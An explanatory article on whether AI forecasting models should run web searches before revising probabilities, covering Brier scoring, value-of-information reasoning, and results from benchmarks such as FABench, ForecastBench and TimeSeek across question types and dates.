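# Tool use and web retrieval in AI forecasting: when a model should gather more evidence before revising a prediction

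## Forecasting questions, scores and the ways a model gets its information

A large language model can act as a forecaster by taking a question about a future event and returning a probability. This is judgmental forecasting, which *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from statistical forecasting. Statistical forecasters fit a mathematical model to tables of data, while judgmental forecasters reason to an estimate from news articles, reports and other unstructured evidence. The best human judgmental forecasters are called superforecasters, after their record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

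Many AI forecasters gather evidence before they answer, using tools such as web searches, database queries or programs that the model writes and runs. Each extra search takes time and costs money, and it can return false or irrelevant information, so developers have to decide when the model should stop searching and answer.

### A question, a date and a rule

One of the 287 yes-or-no questions in FABench, the question set in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), is whether the first official estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%. All the questions have a forecast date of July 1, 2026, and a forecaster may use only information that was public before then. Although the quarter ended on June 30, this question still requires a forecast because the estimate had not yet been published.

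The 0.6% threshold is the growth rate that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) first published for the previous quarter. A fixed rule sets it from figures already public on the forecast date, so the outcome cannot influence the question's wording.

Every such question also needs a resolution rule, which names the source that settles the answer. Here that source is the ONS release of August 13. Investment Week's *'Resilient' UK economy registers 0.4% growth in GDP in Q2 2026* (2026) reported the figure that morning, and the answer was No. Seven weeks later, ONS's *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026) revised that figure to 0.5%. The revision doesn't change the answer at a threshold of 0.6%, but the two releases would have given opposite answers at a threshold of 0.4%, so the rule has to specify the first estimate.

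### What the model lacks

A model's training text ends at its knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a stated cutoff of April 2026, the first month of the quarter in question. The model can use decades of British growth figures from its training to estimate how often growth is faster in one quarter than in the previous one, but it has almost no information on how shops, factories and building sites did in May and June.

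This matters more when something relevant happened after the cutoff. Another FABench question was whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate at 2.50% on July 16. Without tools, the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested extrapolated from a long run of holds and put the chance of another at 0.60 to 0.83. With search, they found evidence published before July 1: a split vote on the bank's committee, guidance from its governor and news of accelerating inflation. All eight lowered their forecasts to 0.30 or below, and the bank raised the rate.

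### Three ways to supply information

In a closed-book forecast, the model gets the question without any retrieved material, though the prompt may still contain relevant information. FABench prompts include the resolution criteria and, for most questions, a short background paragraph. In the growth question, the threshold also reveals the previous quarter's figure.

With fixed context, the model works from material put into its prompt before it starts. Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from prediction markets, fixes the news sources this way. This makes models easy to compare because they all see the same evidence, but it removes the task of finding that evidence, which Alur and colleagues consider arguably the most critical part of forecasting.

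In preset retrieval, a program fills the prompt automatically. For the growth question, it might have a model write three search queries, then run them, keep the ten most relevant articles, summarise them and paste the summaries above the question. A model may do several of these steps, but the designer has fixed the steps and the number of queries in advance. If one summary mentions a survey of business activity that points to a slowdown, the forecasting model cannot look up the survey.

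In agentic search it can. The model chooses each query after reading the results of earlier ones and decides when to stop. Alur and colleagues write the difference compactly. With $q$ for the question, $\mathcal{E}$ for a body of evidence and $p$ for the probability, a forecast from evidence already in hand is

$$(q, \mathcal{E}) \to p,$$

while agentic search replaces the single $\mathcal{E}$ with a chain of $n$ batches, in which each batch of evidence shapes the request for the next and the probability comes only after the last. The chain can also go astray early. Alur and colleagues found that separate runs on the same question diverge considerably, because one run misses a key fact or fixes on the wrong base rate (the frequency of such events in the past), and they therefore combine several runs into one forecast.

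### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, so it cannot open a web page by itself. Instead, it makes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and gives the inputs for it. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then reasons about the result and either makes another call or submits its answer. In this literature, an agent is a model running in this loop.

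FABench agents have two tools. The search tool takes a keyword query of roughly three to eight words and returns ten results by default, each with a title, an address, a date where available and at most 500 characters of text. The reading tool takes an address and returns the document, 20,000 characters at a time. On the growth question, an agent might search for "UK GDP April 2026 estimate", read an article that mentions weak construction output, and search for that next. An agent can make up to 100 calls. If it uses them all, the harness sends an instruction to stop searching and answer. The answer is a structured record containing a probability, a point forecast for numerical questions, and a brief rationale.

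Few agents come near the limit. In the standard setting, where agents search both a news archive and the live web, GPT-6 Astra averaged about ten calls per question (six searches and four page reads). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, averaged 33. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged fewer than four calls and read less than one full page per question, so it mostly forecast from the snippets in its search results.

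The loop uses many more input tokens (word fragments) than a single answer because each new call to the model includes the text so far. GPT-6 Astra's input per question rose from about 5,000 tokens without tools to about 206,000 with them. The loop is also slow, mostly because of time spent outside the model. Wang and colleagues found that tool calls and waiting took 83% of the time over six hours of FABench runs.

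### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The growth question resolved No, so a forecast of 0.3 scores 0.09 and a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.49. Answering 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. On the Bank of Korea question, the closed-book forecasts score between 0.36 and 0.69, and the forecasts made with search score 0.09 at worst.

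Squaring the error gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. Suppose an event has a true chance $p$ and the forecaster reports $f$. The expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $f$ equals $p$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The second term is what remains even for a forecaster who reports the chance exactly. At a chance of 70% it is 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 of a constant 0.5, and only evidence that separates the cases that will happen from those that will not can bring it down.

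Squared probabilities are hard to read, and Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index as a remedy:

$$\text{BI} = 100\,(1 - \sqrt{\text{BS}}).$$

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, and one that always predicts 0.5 scores 50. Subtracting the index from 100, dividing by 100 and squaring the result gives the Brier score. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.3 on FABench without tools, which converts to a Brier score of about 0.209 (0.457 squared). With search it scored 58.4, which converts to about 0.173 (0.416 squared). Search therefore cut its Brier score by about 0.036, or roughly a sixth.

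An index of 58.4 is the score a forecaster would get by giving 58.4% to every event that happened and 41.6% to every event that did not. It is not the percentage of answers that were right. Kučinskas and colleagues point out that a forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that did not would always be on the right side of 50% but would score only 51.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, specifies that the square root comes after the averaging. Taking it for each question separately would turn the index into a measure of average absolute error, which rewards a forecaster for rounding every probability to 0 or 1. Even in its correct form, the index is not strictly proper, and Kučinskas and colleagues corrected their first version on this point. With as few as ten independent questions, though, honest reporting is very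 close to the best strategy.

Scores from different sets of questions do not compare, because some sets are easier than others:

| Forecaster and question set | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5, any set | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| GPT-6 Astra, closed-book, FABench (July 2026) | 54.3 | 0.209 |
| GPT-6 Astra with search, FABench (July 2026) | 58.4 | 0.173 |
| Constant forecast at the Yes rate, 300 market questions (March 2026) | 58.4 | 0.173 |
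| Superforecasters, ForecastBench (adjusted for difficulty) | 70.6 | 0.086 |

The fourth row comes from an earlier set that Wang and colleagues drew from the prediction market Polymarket. Only 22% of those questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who knew that rate in advance and gave 22% for every question would have matched the best searching agent's score on the July set without knowing anything else about the events.

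The Brier skill score deals with this by dividing by a baseline's score on the same questions. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013), a study of temperature forecasts, gives the usual definition, the fraction by which one forecaster improves on another. With the market price as the baseline,

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}_{\text{model}}}{\text{BS}_{\text{market}}}.$$

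If the market scored 0.180 on some set and a model scored 0.173, the model's skill would be about 0.04. Readers should check the formula behind any reported figure, because *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a score with no baseline forecaster, which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors over all the outcomes a model lists. Giving 0.55 to the team that won the Super Bowl, 0.25 to one loser and 0.10 to another earns 0.725 on that scale, regardless of how well a market did on the same question.

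A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows that two calibrated forecasters can still differ in accuracy. Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

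Calibration matters as well as accuracy, because people who use a probability to decide whether to act need events forecast at 70% to happen about 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins by probability and finding the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. In the standard search setting, the average gap was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two models were within one index point of each other in accuracy.

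### Markets, live tests and backtests

A prediction-market contract typically pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 35 cents can be read as a 35% chance. Traders with money at stake have usually taken in the public news, which makes the price a hard baseline to beat. On the 54 FABench questions with a matching Polymarket contract, every model without tools scored below the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 index points. With search, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it.

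That result should be discounted somewhat, because 54 questions is a small sample and many of the markets were thin. Among the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket, the median contract had about $10,400 in lifetime trades, and one had only $732. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, Alur and colleagues found their own search-based system slightly less accurate than the market price. Combining the system's forecasts with the price gave better predictions than the price alone, so the system contributed something the traders had missed.

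Such comparisons can use live tests or backtests. A live test asks questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A live forecast of UK growth made on July 1 could not have been scored for six weeks, and a model tested after that would have needed different questions. A backtest uses questions that have already resolved and limits the forecaster to what was public at the forecast date. Scores are available immediately, and any number of models can take the same test, provided their training stopped before the forecast date. However, backtests risk leakage, in which later information reaches the forecaster and inflates its score.

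### From ForecastQA to the present

Research on the problem began with backtests. In 2021 Jin and colleagues published ForecastQA, a set of questions built from news articles, which let a model consult only articles published before a question's date. In 2022 Zou and colleagues published Autocast, which paired questions from forecasting tournaments with a dated news archive. Models of the time did far worse than people on both. By 2024 Halawi and colleagues had built a preset pipeline of news retrieval and prompting that came close to the accuracy of human crowds. In 2025 Alur and colleagues reported that agentic search, combined with pooling several runs and a statistical correction, had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a live benchmark.

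The most recent direct contest between people and machines is the Summer 2026 tournament on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score, which Metaculus uses here instead of the Brier score, is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 0.26 points means that, on a typical question, the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about a quarter of one percent higher than the bots did. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, which means their probability was about 22% higher.

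A test can miss a real difference, and only the pooled forecasts of the strongest bots nearly tied with the professionals. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. In the individual rankings, four professionals finished ahead of every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reached a similar verdict in July 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading one, from the company Cassi AI, writes its own sub-questions and search queries, filters what it retrieves and pools the forecasts of several models. It was the first system named on the leaderboard to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from forecasting platforms and markets. The institute adds the serious caveat that it last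 collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since had to extrapolate from them statistically.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes that objection. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a stake, but its complaints are specific. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although in practice they discuss and revise them. It is also unclear how independently the leading systems forecast, given that GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had produced forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. The complaint about an ageing human baseline does not apply to the Metaculus result, where both teams forecast the same questions in the same season. The concern about copying is harder to dismiss. FABench blocks prediction-market sites for this reason, and anyone evaluating a forecaster that searches the web should check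 whether it could see the market price.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that they could not compete. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, credits the change largely to research capacity. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's electoral board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further and argues that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. Alexander is less sure about other kinds, including conditional questions such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Specialists at the Forecasting Research Institute still expected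 the best superforecasters to do better on conditional questions. At least one company tries to forecast whether the victory would itself cause the crash, but no study has measured how well that works. Alexander also reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year.

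## Whether to search at all: the calculation and the evidence by type of question

A search is worth making when the expected improvement in the forecast justifies the resources the search uses. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information, a concept Ronald Howard set out in a 1966 paper. A forecaster has to estimate it before seeing any results. Under the Brier score, it depends on three quantities.

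### What a search is worth

Suppose the evidence in hand warrants a probability of $p$, and the evidence after a search will warrant $r$. Before the search, $r$ is unknown, but its expected value must equal $p$. If the forecaster expected the results to raise the probability on average, the evidence in hand would already warrant a higher one. A model's reported probability may differ from the one its evidence warrants, so let $q_0$ be its report before the search and $q$ its report afterwards.

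A forecaster who reports $f$ when the chance is $p$ has an expected Brier score of $(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Without a search, the model's expected score is therefore

$$(q_0-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

With a search, it is the same expression in $q$ and $r$, averaged over the possible results:

$$E[(q-r)^2] + E[r(1-r)] = E[(q-r)^2] + p(1-p) - \text{Var}(r).$$

The two sides are equal because $r$ averages to $p$, which makes $E[r^2]$ equal to $p^2 + \text{Var}(r)$. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the gain, and the search pays when

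$$\text{Var}(r) + (q_0-p)^2 - E[(q-r)^2] > \text{cost}.$$

The variance of $r$ measures how much the results can change the forecast of someone who reads them correctly. The second term is the error in the model's current answer, which a new answer replaces. The third term is the model's error in reading the results.

Suppose the model gives an event a 30% chance and the evidence warrants exactly that, so $p = q_0 = 0.30$ and the expected score is 0.21. A search has a 25% chance of finding a report that raises the warranted probability to 0.75. If it finds no such report, the warranted probability drops to 0.15. The variance of the warranted probability after the search is therefore $0.25 \times 0.45^2 + 0.75 \times 0.15^2 = 0.0675$. If the model reads the results correctly, its expected score falls by this amount to 0.1425, a drop of about a third.

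Now suppose the search returns only empty commentary, so the warranted probability stays at 0.30. Half the time, the model takes the commentary seriously and moves to 0.60. The reading error is then $0.5 \times 0.30^2 = 0.045$, and the expected score rises to 0.255, slightly worse than answering 0.5 to everything. The results in the first example were informative enough that the model could misjudge every one by 25 percentage points and still come out a little ahead, but here any misreading makes the expected score worse.

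The variance of $r$ is at most $p(1-p)$, and it reaches that maximum only if the search settles the question. A search can therefore improve the expected score by up to 0.25 when the evidence puts an event at 50%, but by at most 0.0475 when the evidence puts it at 95%. A model's confidence is not enough reason to skip the search, because a wrongly confident model cannot calculate its own $(q_0-p)^2$ and so underestimates what it could gain.

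The cost of a search must be in the same units as the score, and the conversion depends on the decision the forecast will serve. Suppose a firm can pay \$500 for a precaution that prevents a \$1,000 loss. It should pay if the loss is more than 50% likely. At 30%, it should take the risk, at an expected cost of \$300. Now suppose a search would raise the forecast to 75% a quarter of the time and lower it to 15% otherwise. The firm would pay \$500 in the first case and accept an expected loss of \$150 in the second, for an average of \$237.50, so the search is worth \$62.50. If the precaution cost \$800, neither result would justify buying it, and the search would be worth nothing to the firm even though it would improve the Brier score by an average of 0.0675.

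A developer rarely knows which decisions a forecast will inform. If the price of the precaution is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the full loss, a search is worth, on average, half the Brier gain times the loss, or \$33.75 in this example. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) puts the token cost of one forecast with search at about 24 cents for Claude Opus 4.5. By the same formula, a Brier gain of 0.0675 covers that cost once the possible loss reaches about \$7. For most questions that anyone would pay to have forecast, this cost matters less than the risk of misreading the search results.

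*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of comparison to a different problem, deciding whether a language-model agent should ask a user what an ambiguous request means. The agent lists several guesses at what the user wants, simulates the user's answer under each, and estimates how much better its next action would be with that answer. It asks only if the value of asking, after subtracting a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting at once. In a household-planning test, it satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned for the task, which satisfied 44%.

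A forecasting model could make a similar estimate by listing what a search might return and what probability each result would warrant, but it would have to predict evidence it has never seen. The alternative is to look at how much search has helped on similar questions. Researchers measure this by running the same model with and without search, which gives the net gain but not the three terms separately.

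### The null results of 2024

Zou and colleagues (2022) reported that adding relevant news articles improved forecasts on Autocast, and Halawi and colleagues (2024) found that their pipeline did worse without retrieval. Two other comparisons from 2024 found no gain. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 1,000 questions, half of which asked about pairs of events. The runs with news used preset retrieval. Some prompts for market questions also included the crowd forecast, meaning the market price or a forecasting platform's pooled prediction.

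For the four models with complete results, the Brier scores were as follows:

| Model | No news | News | Crowd forecast, no news | Crowd forecast and news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.144 | 0.154 | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.126 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.128 | 0.137 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.145 | 0.147 | 0.134 | 0.139 |

Karger and colleagues concluded that news did not improve performance, but the table shows that the score got worse with news in all eight comparisons.

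When the prompt left out the crowd forecast, news worsened the scores on questions about data series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger would rise by at least 10%. The scores worsened by 0.004 to 0.039, probably because articles seldom contain the series in question. News barely changed the scores on market questions. When the prompt included the crowd forecast, news worsened the market scores too, by 0.005 to 0.023. The formula predicts this if the crowd forecast already reflects most of the useful news and the model moves away from it after reading the articles.

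The scoring exaggerates this last effect. For markets that had not yet resolved, Karger and colleagues scored each forecast against the crowd's latest one. A model that moved away from the crowd lost points immediately, even if its forecast later turned out to be right.

The other null result comes from a much smaller test. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) put 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament to twelve models. GPT-4 scored 0.15 without Bing search and 0.16 with it. The difference was reversed for Google's PaLM 2, where the version with internet access scored 0.19 and the version without it scored 0.23. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Schoenegger and colleagues said they had no evidence for or against an effect of internet access.

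This result is too imprecise to count against search. GPT-4's scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, which over 31 questions gives each average a standard error of about 0.02. With the type of test used, the two versions' averages would have had to differ by more than 0.05 to be distinguishable from chance. Search improved GPT-6 Astra's score on FABench by only 0.036, and the test would probably have missed an effect of that size.

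In 2025, Alur and colleagues argued in response that the earlier pipelines had been too simple. In their tests on ForecastBench, the weakest search method scored 0.1217, barely better than the 0.1230 without search, while their best agentic search scored 0.1140. But *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news made some forecasts better and others worse.

### What a market price leaves to find

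Alur and colleagues' second explanation for the null results was that many of the prompts contained a market price. Prices reflect news quickly, so a model that sees the price hardly needs to find the news itself. For example, on June 27, 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok 4 would come out just after July 4, and the price of a contract on its release by the end of the year jumped to between 95 and 99 cents.

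To test this, they ran their forecaster on ForecastBench's market questions with and without search, and with and without the market price in the prompt. When the price was left out, they also blocked the largest prediction-market sites.

| | No search | Agentic search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No market price | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| Market price in the prompt | 0.103 | 0.075 | 0.028 |

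Search helps almost as much when the model already has the price. It lowers the score by 0.028 with the price and 0.031 without it, about 27% of the starting score either way. They concluded instead that the price strongly reduces the effect of search, because the price alone takes the model from 0.116 to 0.103, or 42% of the way to the 0.085 it reaches with search alone. But the 42% measures how well the price can replace search, not how much search adds once the model has the price. If the price had contained nothing beyond what search also found, the two together would have scored 0.085, and search would have added only 0.018.

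The price therefore explains little of the earlier failures. ForecastBench's results support this, since news did not help there even when the prompt omitted the crowd forecast. Search quality is the better explanation. However, this subset has only 76 questions, too few to distinguish a gain of 0.031 from one of 0.028. Alur and colleagues also estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained information from after the forecast date, which would make both search scores look better than they should.

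Seeing the price can help a forecaster far more than it did in that experiment, where it improved the searching model's score by only 0.010. Afifi and colleagues gave six models the same tools on 265 resolved Polymarket questions and compared their scores with and without access to the price. Withholding it worsened the Brier score by 0.055 to 0.075 for four leading models from Anthropic and Google, and by about 0.04 for two versions of a small open-weight model, one of which the team had trained on this task.

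When the models could see the market price, they all scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's own 0.189, and none reliably beat it. Without the price, the best score was 0.254, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. Afifi and colleagues present the 0.254 as a win for their trained model over larger ones. It did beat them, but every model that relied on its own research, including theirs, would have done better by answering 0.5 to every question.

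The test's design made research look poor in two ways. It included only questions with a market price between 0.10 and 0.90, which removed the easy ones, and it limited each agent to three web searches, with strict filters on the results. Two of Claude Opus 4.5's three searches returned nothing when it forecast whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. It answered 0.35 when the market price was 0.11, and the market resolved No.

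A user who wants the most accurate forecast should give the model the market price if one exists, but should withhold it when comparing forecasters, because models that see the price converge on it. Afifi and colleagues point out that the result of a comparison between agents can reverse depending on which of them sees the price.

### How much search adds now

In FABench, the cleanest recent comparison, Wang and colleagues ran eight models on the same 287 questions in four settings: no tools, an offline archive, screened web search, and both together. The archive holds about 20 million English news pages that a crawler saved before July 1, 2026, along with old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles. Because all of this material predates the forecast date, it cannot contain the outcomes. A separate model checks the timing of each live web page before the agent sees it, since those pages can contain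 the outcomes.

The table gives each model's Brier Index without tools, its gain in the other settings, and the number of full pages it read per question when it had both sources.

| Model | No tools | Archive | Web | Both | Pages read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | +5.0 | +6.4 | +5.8 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | +3.5 | +4.7 | +4.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | +3.2 | +4.0 | +4.1 | 4.3 |
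| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | +3.0 | +4.1 | +4.1 | 3.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | +2.6 | +3.2 | +3.0 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | +1.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | +2.5 | +2.8 | +2.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 | 0.6 |

Search helped every model in every setting. With both sources, the average gain was 3.4 index points, or roughly 0.03 on the Brier score. The comparison is slightly uneven for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, which left about 22 questions unanswered in each single-source setting, most of them political.

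The archive alone produced about four fifths of the full gain, so most of the improvement cannot come from leaked answers. Web search alone scored higher than the archive for all eight models, but never by more than 1.5 points. Some of that lead may come from leakage, and some must come from company and government pages that a news crawler misses.

The amount a model gained from search correlated strongly with how many pages it read (a rank correlation of 0.83) and only weakly with how well it forecast without tools (0.24). Kimi K3 was next to last without tools but came within about a point of the leaders once it could search, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from first to fourth. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that a model's rank depends less on what it knows than on how much it researches.

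That interpretation is plausible, but a correlation across eight models can't show that it's right. The models chose how much to read, so those that read more may also be better at using what they find. Qwen3.8-27B read almost as many pages as GPT-6 Astra and gained little more than half as much. A proper test would vary how much the same model reads on the same questions.

Search does not always improve forecasts. In an earlier run of the same benchmark, with 232 questions and a forecast date of March 1, 2026, Wang and colleagues allowed at most 20 tool calls instead of 100. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 54.1 without tools, 52.6 with the archive and 53.6 with the web. In July the same model gained 4.2 points and made 33 calls per question. The lower limit may explain the difference, but the questions and the search software also changed. On a second March set of 300 Polymarket questions, three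 other models each gained between 0.5 and 2.3 points from the archive.

On the 54 July questions with a matching market, search brought most of the agents' forecasts close to the market price, which none of them could see. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents were collecting the same public information that was already reflected in the price. Some of the matches are approximate, since 21 of the 54 are FABench's own questions paired with a similar contract, and only two of those 21 resolve by exactly the same rule as the contract.

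The agents in Afifi and colleagues' test did much worse than the market when the same information was withheld from them. They were older models with three searches each, and they faced only questions on which traders were undecided. FABench did not limit its questions in this way, and it included markets with very little trading, whose prices are easier to match.

### Subjects

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compares forecasts made with and without web search, across different subjects and at different points in a market's life. It uses 150 yes-or-no markets from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, with 30 in each of five subjects. Ten models forecast each market as of five dates, from just after it opened to just before it closed, once with search and once without. None of the models saw the market price. They included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so they were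 a generation or more behind those in FABench.

Search improved the overall Brier skill score of all ten models, measured against the market price on the same date, by 0.14 to 0.59. An improvement of 0.14 means that search lowered the model's Brier score by an amount equal to 14% of the market's Brier score. Search made the skill score worse in six of the 50 combinations of model and date.

The next table compares the average gain across all models in each study. TimeSeek groups science and technology together, and its economy figures are for macroeconomic markets.

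| Subject | FABench questions | FABench, archive | FABench, both sources | TimeSeek, change in skill | TimeSeek, models helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 65 | +3.7 | +2.7 | +0.96 | 10 of 10 |
| Finance | 77 | +4.5 | +4.3 | +0.07 | 5 of 10 |
| Technology | 27 | +3.5 | +6.3 | −0.03 | 4 of 10 |
| Sports | 17 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +0.39 | 10 of 10 |
| Politics | 33 | +0.4 | +2.1 | −0.08 | 3 of 10 |
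| Geopolitics | 15 | −2.3 | −0.7 | | |
| Health | 24 | +2.3 | +4.0 | | |
| Culture | 16 | +1.7 | +5.4 | | |
| Weather | 13 | +1.3 | +4.3 | | |

In both studies, search clearly helps with economic questions. Statistical agencies and central banks publish on a schedule and the press covers them closely, so much of the relevant evidence is public before the outcome. Search helps less with political questions, though the two studies' results match less closely there. The most striking case in TimeSeek is GPT-5.2 on political markets. Its skill score was −0.005 without search, nearly matching the market, and fell to −0.484 with search.

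The studies disagree on finance, technology and sports. Wang and colleagues attribute their large gains in technology, health and culture to the type of question. Many of these questions are about whether an announced event, such as a drug approval or a film opening, will happen as planned, and the best evidence is on the websites of companies, regulators and trade publications. This explanation fits the larger gains they found when agents could search the web as well as the news archive. But TimeSeek's agents could also search the web, and searching made most of them worse on science and technology questions.

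A question's subject is probably too coarse a guide to whether a model should search. "Finance" covers a company's quarterly earnings, which the company's own guidance helps a great deal to predict, and also its share price on a given day, which yesterday's news does little to predict. It is more useful for a developer to ask whether someone has already published a document that would change the forecast. An official schedule, a regulator's filing or a committee's recorded vote can do that. In geopolitics, as Wang and colleagues point out, most of what is available before the event is commentary and competing predictions about an unresolved situation. In terms of the formula, such material has a small $\text{Var}(r)$ and is easy to misread.

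The figures for individual subjects are all imprecise. FABench's loss in geopolitics comes from 15 questions, all with the same forecast date. The difference between its two main search settings on those questions has a 95% interval from −2.1 to +6.3 points, so an average loss of 0.7 could easily be noise. Lee and colleagues give no intervals, and their five forecasts on each market are far from independent.

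The evidence does seem solid that an overall gain hides losses. With both sources, every FABench model lost accuracy in at least one subject, and the largest loss was Kimi K3's 4.8 points in geopolitics. Search turned 41 bad forecasts into good ones and 11 good ones into bad ones. Forecasts can also remain poor after a large gain. Scores on culture questions rose 5.4 points to an average of only 49.1, slightly below what a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored.

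### Dates

In TimeSeek, search helps much more as a market nears its close. It improved the ten models' average skill score by 0.06 just after the market opened, about 0.20 a quarter of the way through, 0.23 at the midpoint, 0.34 at three quarters and 1.18 just before the close. Three of the six cases where search hurt came at the first date, and none came at the last.

This pattern makes sense because a model without tools has the same information on the last day as on the first, while the public record keeps growing. For a market on whether a bill will pass by Friday, an article from Thursday will usually be more useful than one from the month before.

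Part of the increase comes from the unit of measurement, though. The skill score divides by the market's Brier score, which shrinks as traders become more certain of the outcome. Suppose the market scored 0.18 at the start and 0.06 at the end. The early skill gain of 0.06 would then equal about 0.011 on the Brier score, and the later gain of 1.18 would equal about 0.071. The later gain would still be six or seven times as large, instead of twenty.

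Leakage may account for some of the rest. Lee and colleagues relied on a date filter to limit search results to pages from before the forecast date, but such filters can let through an old page whose text has since changed. For forecasts made just before a question closes, text written only a day or two later can reveal the answer, so leakage would inflate the late gains most.

The agents cannot have read the outcome very often, or they would have beaten the market. On the last date, all ten models still trailed it badly with search, with skill scores between −0.73 and −1.74. Still, the late figures are less trustworthy than FABench's archive results, and nobody has repeated the comparison across a market's life with an archive that cannot leak the outcome.

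### Predicting, searching or deferring to the market

Lee and colleagues propose that a system should choose among three actions for each question: predict without searching, search and then predict, or adopt the market price. They describe, but have not built, a function that would use a question's features to pick an action and set a search budget. It would be trained to optimize a proper score such as the Brier score.

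Their results do show why such a choice could improve forecasts. Deferring to the market always has a skill score of zero, because the market is the baseline. Just after a market opened, GPT-5.2 scored +0.125 from memory and +0.085 with search, so it should have predicted without searching. Claude Opus 4.5 should have searched on the same date, since it scored about −0.02 from memory and +0.167 with search. By the last date, every model would have done best to copy the market price.

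The market price also helps in deciding whether to search. With search, seven of the ten models beat the market when the price was between 40 and 60 cents, but all ten did much worse than the market when it was below 10 or above 90 cents. Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the market by more than 20 percentage points in 303 forecasts. Among these, it was closer to the outcome than the market was in 81% of cases where the price was near 50 cents, but in only 20% where the price was close to 0 or 100 cents.

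The ceiling on $\text{Var}(r)$ explains much of this. If a price of 5 cents is accurate, its expected Brier score is 0.0475, and a search can improve it by at most that much. A model that reads a few alarming articles and answers 0.25 worsens its expected score by 0.04. At 50 cents, a search can improve the score by up to 0.25, and the same 20-point error worsens it by only 0.04.

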